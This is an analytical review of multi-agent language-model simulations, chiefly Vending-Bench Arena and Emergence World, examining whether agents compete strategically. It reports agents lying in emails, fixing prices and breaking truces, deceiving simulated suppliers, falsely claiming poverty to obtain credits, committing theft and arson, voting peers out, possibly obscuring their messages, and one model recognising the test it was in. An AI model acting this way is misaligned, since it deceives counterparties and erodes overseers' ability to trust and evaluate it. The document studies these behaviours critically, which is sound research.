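Restraint can preserve a resource while the agents that depend on it still starve, as happened to Mistral Large 3's fishers. There is even less evidence that taking more than others gave any agent a lasting advantage.

Most of these worlds could hardly have shown one. In GovSim, a large catch doesn't help an agent catch more later. Rehm's agents could use savings to survive a bad round, but each run lasted only 12 rounds. Masumori and Ikegami's starving pairs had no food to compete for after an attack.

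TerraLingua runs long enough to show a lasting advantage, but its agents don't live long enough to hold one themselves. An agent with 30 steps left can use at most 30 energy to stay alive, and anything more is useful only for actions such as having children or making gifts. One note advertised food worth 386 energy, almost four full lifetimes' supply. A lasting advantage would therefore have to pass to an agent's descendants, perhaps through energy that parents give their children or texts that keep others away from good land.

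Some agents tried to gain power over others. Late in one run, an agent wrote a note ordering all beings to report to a "command hub" and threatening those that refused. About 60 steps later, a manifesto for independence appeared, and further orders and manifestos followed. The paper quotes these texts but doesn't report whether anyone obeyed or whether the agents giving orders ended up with more energy.

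The researchers have released their data, so others could follow each family's energy from one generation to the next and check whether families that were ahead early in a run were still ahead several lifetimes later.

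## Competition between agents

Two agents compete when one agent's gain lowers the other's and each can respond to the other's moves. For example, two sellers on the same street compete because a price cut by one takes customers from the other, which can then cut its own price. But both can gain by agreeing to keep prices high, so competition in this sense isn't always zero-sum.

In many contests between models, each model does the same task separately and the results are then ranked. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, but Astra's earnings did not reduce Opus's. A leaderboard can make such scores look like the result of direct competition, because one model can move up only if another moves down.

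### Contests in the AI Village

The AI Village, whose agents share a group chat but have their own computers, held several contests in 2025. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise shop contest with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its rivals. The agents may have been competing for the same customers, but Tekofsky doesn't describe any agent luring a buyer away from another shop or changing its prices in response to a competitor. One rival, Gemini 2.5 Pro, misclicked so often that it couldn't list a product for most of two weeks. Opus 4's lead may show little beyond its ability to operate a web shop.

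In the week-long games contest, agents were scored in parallel, since one agent finishing a game didn't stop others from finishing it, but they could talk and copy each other's choices. When AI Digest repeated the contest without sharing in the chat, agents stuck with the first game they picked. An agent that wanted to come first should have kept quiet about an easy game or recommended a hard one, but Tekofsky mentions no agent that did either.

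The chess tournament was a real competition, but the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. DeepSeek's agent won the tournament by using it. Since Stockfish anticipated the opponents' replies, the win shows that the agent was willing to use an outside tool but is almost no evidence of its own ability to anticipate an opponent's moves.

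### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Andon Labs, which has models run simulated and real businesses, also built Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of its vending test that puts several AI-run businesses in one place. The original was meant to test whether an AI could keep a business going through a long series of decisions (AI Engineer, 2026, summarising a talk by co-founder Lukas Petersson).

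The fullest research account is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), which has four authors, including Petersson. In its experiments, a group of agents, usually four, ran vending machines at the same location and served the same customers for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. An agent that failed to pay for ten days in a row went out of business.

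The agents buy stock from outside suppliers and set their own retail prices. They can see their rivals' prices and stock, email each other privately, and send each other money or goods. They can't rob each other or burn anything down, as some agents in Emergence World did, so they can hurt a rival only through prices, deals or lies. They are instructed to run the business profitably. According to Li and colleagues, the instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception and collusion.

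The Arena meets the five conditions for a test of strategy better than any of the worlds described so far. Agents compete for the same customers but can gain from deals, cash and stock carry over from day to day, and opponents can adapt. Every agent's success is measured by profit. Andon Labs can also rerun the same line-up, although it typically does so only about four times. Outside researchers have to ask the company for access.

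Li and colleagues compared how 12 models performed in the Arena and alone. Nine earned less in the Arena, where the mean profit was $1,447, compared with $3,076 alone. The flagship models had the largest falls. Some of the decline can be explained without strategy, because several machines in the Arena shared one pool of customers.

### Lies, promises and mistakes

Li and colleagues also analysed 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for threats, manipulation, collusion and false claims, and checked the factual claims against the simulator's logs. They found that 12.6 per cent of the emails fell into one of these categories, and every run contained some. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6, trading as Charlie Downs, asked Gemini 3 Pro to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

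About 65 per cent of the flagged emails contained false claims and about 21 per cent involved collusion. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Most were about supposed past events, such as payments. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and in 73 per cent of these cases they had looked at the records within the past simulated day. Reasoning summaries were available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none confirmed an intention to deceive, though such summaries can leave intentions out. However, 69 emails that looked innocent came with reasoning that showed knowing misrepresentation.

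Promises were also unreliable. Agents carried out only 31.5 per cent of the promises to send money or goods that they made in ordinary emails, compared with 56.9 per cent of those in flagged emails. The flagged emails contained only 58 such promises, against 467 in ordinary emails. Li and colleagues take the higher figure as evidence that the flagged emails weren't just confused talk. Alternatively, agents may have had more reason to keep their promises when they were trying to win a rival over to a price deal.

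The agents responded to how others treated them. The odds that an email was flagged were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had sent the sender a flagged email among their previous five. Li and colleagues found no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones for flagged emails. A model's rank when playing alone was also unrelated to how often its emails were flagged (rank correlation of −0.07).

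These results depend on a classifier that caught only 57 per cent of the problematic emails in a sample of 50 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Two classifiers from other companies flagged slightly fewer emails overall, at 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

### Broken truces in 2026

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five later Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these offers and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 finished behind both of them, although it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did and planned to turn one rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate.

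Fable 5 also ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models did.

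In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks. According to TechCrunch's account of the opening, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Libero's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale?* reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then proposed dividing up the market. Sol replied by asking for minimum prices on similar products, but Opus refused. Opus later proposed its own minimums while quietly cutting prices on its most profitable products. Sol rejected the offer and reported Opus to management.

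Kimi K3 fared worst. Opus 5 promised Kimi not to lower its water price again that year, but twelve days later it followed a price cut by Sol, going from $2.45 to $2.29. According to TechFeed, Opus broke an agreement with Kimi and didn't mention it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi. Opus also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and other reports attribute 11 of the round's broken truces to Opus, 2 to Sol and 1 to Kimi.

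TechFeed gives the Arena balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so Opus 5, which broke the most truces, came a close second. TechRepublic and Libero got the winner wrong. They present $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this competition, but that is its average from running a business alone.

In the September round, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four Arena games, three of which GPT-6 Sol won. All three models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. But cheating a simulated supplier is different from outwitting a rival that is competing for the same customers.

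| Model | Round | Balance in the Arena | Balance alone | Arena as share of alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | About $7,400 | $9,619 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | About $7,000 | $11,182 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $10,530 | $14,428 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $8,094 | $9,235 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $7,930 | $10,537 | 75% |

Balances from different rounds aren't comparable, because the opponents were different. GPT-6 Sol's larger balance doesn't show that it would have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by $3,000.

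### Two sellers and a price floor

High profits are also ambiguous within a single round. Suppose only two sellers, A and B, are left in the market and both pay $1.50 a bottle, as in July. Customers buy 40 bottles a day from whichever seller is cheaper and split evenly if the prices are equal. Nobody pays more than $2.50. (The demand figures are invented.)

| Prices | A's daily profit | B's daily profit | Joint profit |
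|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Both charge $2.15 | $13.00 | $13.00 | $26.00 |
| A charges $2.14, B charges $2.15 | $25.60 | $0 | $25.60 |
| Both charge $1.51 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

At $2.15, each seller can nearly double its profit by charging a cent less. If both keep undercutting, the price falls to about $1.51, where a further cut would leave no profit. The two sellers then earn a combined 40 cents a day, compared with $26 if they stick to a price agreement. Judged by joint profit, the colluding pair looks 65 times as good at selling drinks, although neither seller has found a cheaper supplier or served an extra customer.

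Economists who study collusion often place the joint profit on a scale from the competitive level to the highest level the sellers could reach together:

collusion index = (observed − competitive) / (maximum − competitive)

For the agreement at $2.15, the index is (26 − 0.40)/(40 − 0.40), or about 0.65. It shows how far prices are from competition, but not why. Two sellers that happened to start at $2.15 and never looked at each other's prices would also score 0.65. Skill is easier to see in costs, because a seller that bargains its supplier down to $1.30 earns another 20 cents a bottle whatever its rival does.

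Arranging an agreement may take skill, and breaking it at the right time may take more. Compared with keeping the agreement, A gains $12.60 for each day its undercutting goes unanswered and loses $12.80 for each day of the price war that follows. Undercutting is therefore profitable only if it goes unanswered for at least slightly longer than the price war lasts. Sol's one-cent cut could have been a good or bad decision, depending on how quickly Opus and Kimi responded and how long they kept their prices down.

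If sellers know which day is the last, they should be more tempted to break an agreement as it approaches, because their rivals have less time to retaliate with a price war. Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in the agents' emails, where the odds that an email contained a lie, a threat, manipulation or collusion fell by about 10 per cent for every 30 simulated days. A seller can break an agreement without writing to anyone, so the emails aren't a direct test, but they show no sign that the agents were planning for the end of the year.

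Agents in simpler markets also collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model agents traded metals by posting bids and asking prices, and a trade occurred whenever a bid met an asking price. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other, and groups of different models didn't always collude less than groups of one model. Agents don't always need to talk to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) studied pricing agents that could only observe each other's prices, and Li and colleagues cite it as an example of tacit collusion.

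### Did the winners anticipate their rivals?

Most of the evidence fits the simple explanation that the winners ran their own businesses more reliably. Li and colleagues found that models made almost the same number of tool calls per day in the Arena (5.73) as alone (5.75), and divided them similarly between pricing, stock and suppliers. Only 2.3 per cent of the Arena calls were emails to competitors. Having rivals didn't change the models' routines much, though they may still have responded to each other by choosing different prices.

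GPT-6 Sol also did best when the three models played alone. Grok 4.7 finished ahead of Opus 5.5 in single-player but slightly behind it in the September Arena, so Andon Labs's conclusion that the two sets of results match is true only of the winner. Opus 5.5's Arena balance was also a larger share of its single-player balance than either rival's was. It may have coped better with competition, or it may have been lucky in four games.

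The July round is harder to explain by reliability alone. Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when they played separately but slightly less when they competed in the Arena. However, the gap in the Arena was only about $400, and Andon Labs gives an uncertainty of $2,094 for Opus 5's solo average. Fable 5's defeat suggests that paying a lot of attention to rivals doesn't guarantee success either.

Sol's price floor is the most likely case of an agent anticipating its rivals. Once the others had agreed to $2.15, Sol knew what they would charge and could undercut them at $2.14. If Sol's reasoning already included that cut before it made the offer, it had predicted and used its rivals' behaviour, but if the idea came afterwards, it had only noticed an opportunity.

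Final balances can't settle this, because an agent can win without anticipating anything. Suppose a rival in the two-seller market charges $2.15 on weekdays and $1.90 at weekends, and keeps to this whatever happens. Three sellers could respond in different ways:

- One always charges $1.89. It sells 40 bottles every day and makes $109.20 a week.
- One charges a cent less than the rival did the day before. It sells nothing on Saturday, is needlessly cheap on Monday, and makes $133.60.
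- One has worked out the pattern, so it charges $2.14 on weekdays and $1.89 at weekends. It makes $159.20.

All three sellers beat the rival, which makes $16 a week against the second seller and nothing against the others. Only the third anticipates the rival, as shown by its price cut on Saturday, before it has lost any customers. An experimenter could run each model against rivals with scripted patterns like this one, change the pattern partway through, and check whether the model's prices start to change before the rival's or keep changing a day later.

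Researchers could also ask models to predict their rivals' moves. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four firms run by different models set prices simultaneously for an unknown number of rounds, and each reply must include a short plan and a short lesson learned. The replies could easily include a forecast of each rival's next price as well. If a model's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rival will repeat its last price, there would be little reason to credit its profits to foresight.

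Such tests would work only if models took the market seriously. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player vending test and remembered from the published paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Despite this, it finished 12th. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were traps, ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

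## Order and conflict in Emergence World

Residents of Emergence World can hurt rivals in cruder ways than the sellers in Vending-Bench Arena can. They can rob or punch a neighbour, set fire to its home, or vote to end its existence. In 2026 Emergence AI, the New York company behind the platform, ran five towns that had the same ten characters, tools and starting conditions and differed only in their language models. One town finished with no recorded crimes and another with 683.

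### How a town works

Each town has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Residents have over 120 tools. The scaffold always offers about 30 of them, such as walking, sending messages and writing a diary. It offers another 40 or so when an agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 more depend on circumstances, mostly on where the agent is, so it must go to the library to do research and to the town hall to propose a law. The software blocks any call that doesn't meet these conditions, whatever the agent claims.

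A resident's energy falls constantly, and the resident dies if it runs out. To recharge, a resident must go home and spend credits. Everyone starts with three credits, and the main honest way to get more is to win a grant that the residents vote on. A resident can also ask for gifts, or steal from someone standing nearby. A theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, but the victim and any bystanders find out who did it.

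Residents can hold a grudge for days because the scaffold puts each resident's relationships into every prompt under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions".

To pass, a proposal needs the support of 70 per cent of all residents, not just of those who vote. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a full town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. The town hall administrator, a software agent that isn't a resident, carries out proposals that pass, which can include creating a new resident. Residents die only if they run out of energy or lose a vote on their removal.

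### Survival, crime and votes

Each town ran for 15 days or until all its agents had died. The crime totals below come from the company's announcement, in which Akkil and colleagues describe one representative run per town. Most of the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
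|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | No votes cast |

The amount of crime in a town doesn't explain whether its residents survived. The Gemini town had the most crime, yet nobody there died. Everyone in the GPT-5-mini town died, despite almost no crime, because they didn't take the actions that would have kept them alive. They did little else either, never voting on their two proposals and declaring only one of 90 possible relationships.

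The Grok town combined neglect with violence. A Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, reports over 100 assaults and six arsons there. But punches don't kill in Emergence World, and at least one resident, Mira, was short of energy but not money. Mira told its neighbours that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15, and it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues used a version of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which may have made it worse at planning.

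The Claude town's 98 per cent approval rate looks like extreme conformity, and the company treats anything above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may explain part of the high rate. Residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, and a proposal passes automatically with its sixth vote in favour. Opponents have little reason to vote, since abstaining has the same effect as voting against, and the approval rate doesn't count those who abstain.

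Gizmodo took the figure to mean that 98 per cent of the proposals passed. That can't be right, because passing 57 of the 58 would have required at least 342 votes in favour, and the residents cast only 332 votes in total.

The Claude town also legislated the most, adding 32 articles to its constitution. Akkil and colleagues describe the twelve measures it passed on the first day as spontaneous. The first they list is a tax on inactivity, proposed by Flora, the town's resource strategist. But Flora's role description already included instructions to push for taxes and make inactivity expensive. The paper gives the number of new articles but no test of whether anyone obeyed them.

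The mixed town may have produced a clear economic winner. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.59, compared with 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.48 in the Claude town. These values aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible Gini among n agents is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three survivors and 0.9 for ten. If the paper uses the standard formula, the richest of the mixed town's three survivors held about nine-tenths of the credits. That would be a larger advantage than any reported in TerraLingua, but the paper doesn't identify the survivor or explain how it got rich.

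### Arson as a named tool

Emergence World gives agents tools for punching, stealing and arson, as well as for hugging and writing a blog. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, but adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could take this as a hint about what sort of character to play.

The prompt contains a similar hint about violence. Besides energy, residents need knowledge, self-care and influence. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, then warns that physical violence is criminal. Some roles also encourage conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", is told to manufacture productive conflict, including through physical confrontation. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to "take what you can", and Flora may use its resources to destabilise rivals.

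Every town had the same tools and prompts, so they can't explain why the Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Claude town none. But the tools and prompts do make the totals hard to interpret. The agent that wrote FoodWarning1 in TerraLingua had to invent its own trick, while an agent in Emergence World can commit arson by picking it from a list. Akkil and colleagues say they included tools like this to create moral dilemmas. They report no comparison with a town that lacked the arson tool, or one whose prompt didn't connect punching with influence. Without such runs, we can't tell how much of the crime the agents would have thought of themselves. Someone who builds similar simulations also argues, in a blog post, that a great deal depends on the tools and economy that developers build in (alphai.cz, 2026).

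Few of the crimes look like attempts to acquire resources. Thefts make up only about one in ten of the violations that the paper itemises for the mixed town. Arson earns nothing, but it could still be strategic because a fire closes a building for four hours. Burning the town hall could delay a vote, and burning a home could stop a resident low on energy from recharging in time. The paper doesn't analyse whether the arsonists chose their targets for such reasons.

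*Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* reports another explanation for the crimes from Emergence's chief executive, who said that the original safety instructions get lost in the noise of long chains of decisions. This explanation doesn't fit the design well, because the scaffold repeats the warnings about violence and theft in the prompt at every turn. The crimes in the Grok town also began without a long chain of decisions. Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, Anchor hit back, and Flora was robbing Anchor about an hour later.

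### False claims of poverty

Residents can also harm each other just by talking. To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag possible deception. They then checked each flagged statement against the credit ledger, which records every transfer, and other logs.

| Town | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
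|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town with no crimes therefore had the most confirmed lies. In a typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, although it still had some. Each resident's prompt shows its current balance, so an honest mistake is less likely here than in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents had to look up past payments.

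The other 11 flags in the Claude town came from two experiments in which residents spread false claims to see whether others would check them. The researchers left these flags out of the confirmed total because it is debatable whether a declared experiment counts as deception.

The raw counts exaggerate the Claude town's lead. An agent that tells the same lie to five neighbours gets five flags, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for 15 days and the Grok town for only four, so the Claude town's 18 confirmed lies amount to 1.2 per day, compared with about one per day in the Grok town. The Gemini town's low count may partly reflect the method, because half of its flagged statements concerned stories that could not be confirmed or refuted from the logs, and a model from the Gemini family judged them.

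The liars also may not have broken a rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but elsewhere they say that no explicit rule forbids it. The published prompts forbid violence, theft and arson. The constitution's five founding articles cover amendments, participation, contribution, identity and the economy, and none bans lying.

The timing of the flags is more informative than their total. The run began on 29 March, and the model flagged nothing in the Claude town until 7 April, the tenth day, so a one-week test would have found neither crime nor deception there. This weakens the paper's suggestion that the first week largely shows where a town is heading.

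Begging under false pretences is easier in a town whose residents trust each other. But to judge whether the lies were good strategy, we would need to know how many credits they brought in and whether neighbours stopped giving once they found out. The ledger should show how many credits the lies brought in, but the paper doesn't report the figure.

Attempts to buy votes or bribe residents almost always failed. Residents of the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes, meaning payments for harming or pressuring a third party. Across all five towns, the researchers confirmed only two vote deals and no completed bribes. In one deal, Flora and Genome in the Grok town voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. In the other, a resident of the mixed town received a payment, then publicly rejected the deal and returned the money.

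Such deals are hard to complete because nobody enforces them. If the buyer pays first, the voter can take the money and vote as it likes, while a buyer who waits for the vote can then refuse to pay. Trust or the prospect of future deals could solve this, but even then a single vote is worth little when a proposal needs six.

The audit corrected many of the model's errors, such as flagging residents for "fabricating" reports of thefts and fires that had really happened, but it has errors of its own. The researchers count as misinformation a claim about Lux, a nonexistent resident of the mixed town. After most of the town had died, the survivors proposed creating Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared. An agent that talked about Lux as a real resident may have believed the town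 hall's record.

### Two crime totals for the mixed town

The most ambitious claim about Emergence World is that safe agents become unsafe in mixed groups. The claim is based on violations in the mixed town, which Akkil and colleagues break down by agent. The rates below are violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in its own town |
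|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of these 237 violations, or 91 per cent. The company's announcement, however, reports 352 crimes in the mixed town. Neither the paper nor the announcement explains the difference.

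Intimidation may account for some of it. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arsons, while a copy of the project's repository page, where Akkil and colleagues list their indicators, includes intimidation as well. But this can't be a complete explanation, because Kade's three violations in the table already include one act of intimidation. The two totals may also come from different runs, or one may include failed attempts. Flora's fires raise a further doubt, since the paper counts 28 in one place and 56 in another. (A third total, 600, is the raw output of the model that looked for violations, which also counted attempts and mere mentions of crimes.)

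The discrepancy affects the comparison between towns. If the missing 115 crimes were distributed like the others, the Grok agents' rate in the mixed town would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.65 per cent. If the Grok agents had committed all of them, which is unlikely, their rate would be 5.5 per cent, higher than in their own town.

### Do safe agents turn unsafe in mixed company?

Kade committed all three of the violations by Claude agents in the mixed town. Lovely, another Claude agent, committed none in 4,046 actions. The company's announcement says more generally that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft there, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. ThePrint quotes a Reddit user who claimed to belong to the team as saying that the Claude models "stole and intimidated" in that town.

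Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions came from a quarrel with Flora. By the tenth day, Flora had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. Kade listed the fires in a threat to Flora, then stole from Flora twice. Lovely responded to the violence in the same town by publishing a statistical analysis of aggression among its residents and building a brick monument to the dead.

Three violations are too few to establish a change. In the Claude town, the same character took 1,826 actions without a violation. At its rate in the mixed town, it would have committed 1.3 on average in that many actions, and none about 26 per cent of the time (e^−1.33). This calculation treats the three violations as independent, but they were one episode, so the evidence for a change is even weaker. The other nine residents of the Claude town also committed no violations, which makes the contrast somewhat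 stronger, although none of them had their homes set on fire.

The lack of provocation in the Claude town matters because an agent can behave differently without changing its strategy. A player that cooperates until someone defects follows the same strategy in every game, but looks peaceful among cooperators and hostile among defectors. Kade may have been ready to retaliate all along. If it had learned that stealing was acceptable, it should also have started robbing residents that hadn't harmed it, and it didn't. Its retaliation was at least an adaptation to an opponent, though apparently not a successful one, since Flora set 12 fires on the twelfth day.

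The record on deception, by contrast, was better in the mixed town. Its two Claude agents told no confirmed lies, while residents of the Claude town told 18. Four of the two agents' statements were flagged, but all were genuine offers of credits for votes. With only two agents and so few episodes, this doesn't show that mixed company made Claude more honest. But citing only Kade's thefts as evidence of a general decline would be just as selective as citing only the absence of lies as evidence of improvement.

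The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. But the two towns' averages cover different characters. The Grok town's rate of 4.6 per cent includes all ten characters, among them Flora and Anchor, who were central to its first fights. In the mixed town, Flora and Anchor ran on Gemini, and Grok ran only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome. Blackbox committed nine of these three agents' ten violations. A fairer test would compare the same three characters in both towns.

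Grok's rate could also have fallen without any change in norms if fewer victims retaliated. In the Grok town, one punch could start a chain of punches, threats and thefts because the victims hit back. If Blackbox punches a neighbour that doesn't respond, the same inclination to fight produces one violation instead of several.

Another piece of evidence for restraint is that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper offers two possible explanations, that the behaviour had reached a natural ceiling or that the population had begun to restrain itself. The company's announcement has a simpler one, namely that seven residents had died. They seem to have included Mira, one of the two main offenders, who cast the deciding vote for its own removal and called this in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". (The Romanian report places this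 episode in the Gemini town, but nobody died there.)

The study suggests that a peaceful town of Claude agents doesn't show how a Claude agent will treat an arsonist, and that a violent town of Grok agents may not predict how Grok agents will behave among other models. The study doesn't show that contact with other models changes an agent's norms. To test that, researchers could move Kade, with its memories of the mixed town, into the Claude town and see whether it robs peaceful neighbours. They could also put a scripted arsonist among ten Claude agents to see whether provocation alone is enough to change their behaviour. Both experiments would need many runs.

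### Reception

Akkil and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, not a ranking of models. They ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same, but their published figures come from a single run per town. They chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently.

The press mostly reported a ranking. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, led with Claude as the safest model and Grok's extinction within four days. In *Research simulation*, heise online wrote that the company tried mixing the models because none could keep a world running alone. In fact, the five towns ran in parallel, and Claude's lost nobody. The OECD entered the study in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in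 Long-Term Simulation* (2026).

Gizmodo was more sceptical. It complained that the experiment didn't seem to define crime, although the paper does define it. It also pointed out that Emergence sells the kind of formally verified safety system that it recommends based on its results. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't mean the logs are wrong.

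### The second season

The company has since run a second season itself. It began on 29 June 2026 and lasted 16 days, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πείραμα με AI agents*. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes seven towns that each used a single model and one that mixed models, with newer and mostly stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

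The Grok town again died out on the fourth day. A Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, says that its residents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. All the other towns lasted more than two weeks, including the one running on GPT-5.5, so the neglect that killed the GPT-5-mini town wasn't common to all of OpenAI's models. The repeated extinction suggests that the first wasn't a fluke. However, both seasons used the same company's world, so its prompts or economy may suit Grok particularly badly.

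This time the researchers also tested how residents reacted to phishing, misinformation and a false report that lawmakers planned to shut down their world. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents in one scenario believed false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Because a 70 per cent vote is fatal in this world, spreading a rumour could be an easy way to remove a rival. Barkley doesn't report who started the claim or what that agent gained from the death, so we can't tell from this account whether an agent used a rumour that way.

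Most of the coverage was about the agents' language. La Nación reports that the researchers couldn't understand up to about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini town, 50 per cent in the GPT town and over 40 per cent in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the share stayed below 5 per cent almost throughout. Satya Nitta, the chief executive, sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent.

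The phrases that the researchers could decode look more like workplace jargon than concealment. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant that someone had checked for a signal and found none. In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute. People who work together for weeks also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow. Evidence of concealment would be stronger if the agents wrote plainly when they thought only other agents could read their messages and obscurely when they thought humans were watching.

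## What populations built from one model do not test

Most towns in Emergence World ran on a single model, as did Smallville, TerraLingua and GovSim's groups of fishers. The peaceful Claude town therefore shows how Claude agents treat other Claude agents. The argument against reading more into such results goes like this:

1. Copies of a model share its knowledge, habits and errors.
2. They can therefore predict and trust each other unusually well.
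3. So success among copies doesn't establish that a model would succeed against anyone else.

Experiments support much of this, except that copies seem to trust each other only if their model is fairly trusting to begin with.

### Shared answers and shared errors

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match another subject's answer, or avoid matching it, without communicating. People played with people, and models played with copies of themselves.

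| Task | Answers that matched: people | Answers that matched: copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| Give a different answer | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies also matched more often than people when nothing depended on it, and this was true of all 16 models.

Copies of one model coordinate well when everyone should do the same thing and badly when they should spread out. If ten foragers all avoid the most obvious patch of food and choose the same less obvious one, they still compete for the same food. A single-model population can therefore make the model look worse at strategy than it is, as well as better.

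The models often reasoned correctly that they needed an obscure answer, but copies of a model apparently tended to settle on the same ones. Suppose a model picks the letter Q half the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining 25 letters. Two copies then match 26 per cent of the time (0.5² + 25 × 0.02²), whereas two players choosing at random match less than 4 per cent of the time (1/26). Models did better when told to write a long list and pick from it at random, or when run at a higher temperature, which makes output more random. But people were still better at giving different answers, even when the temperature was extreme.

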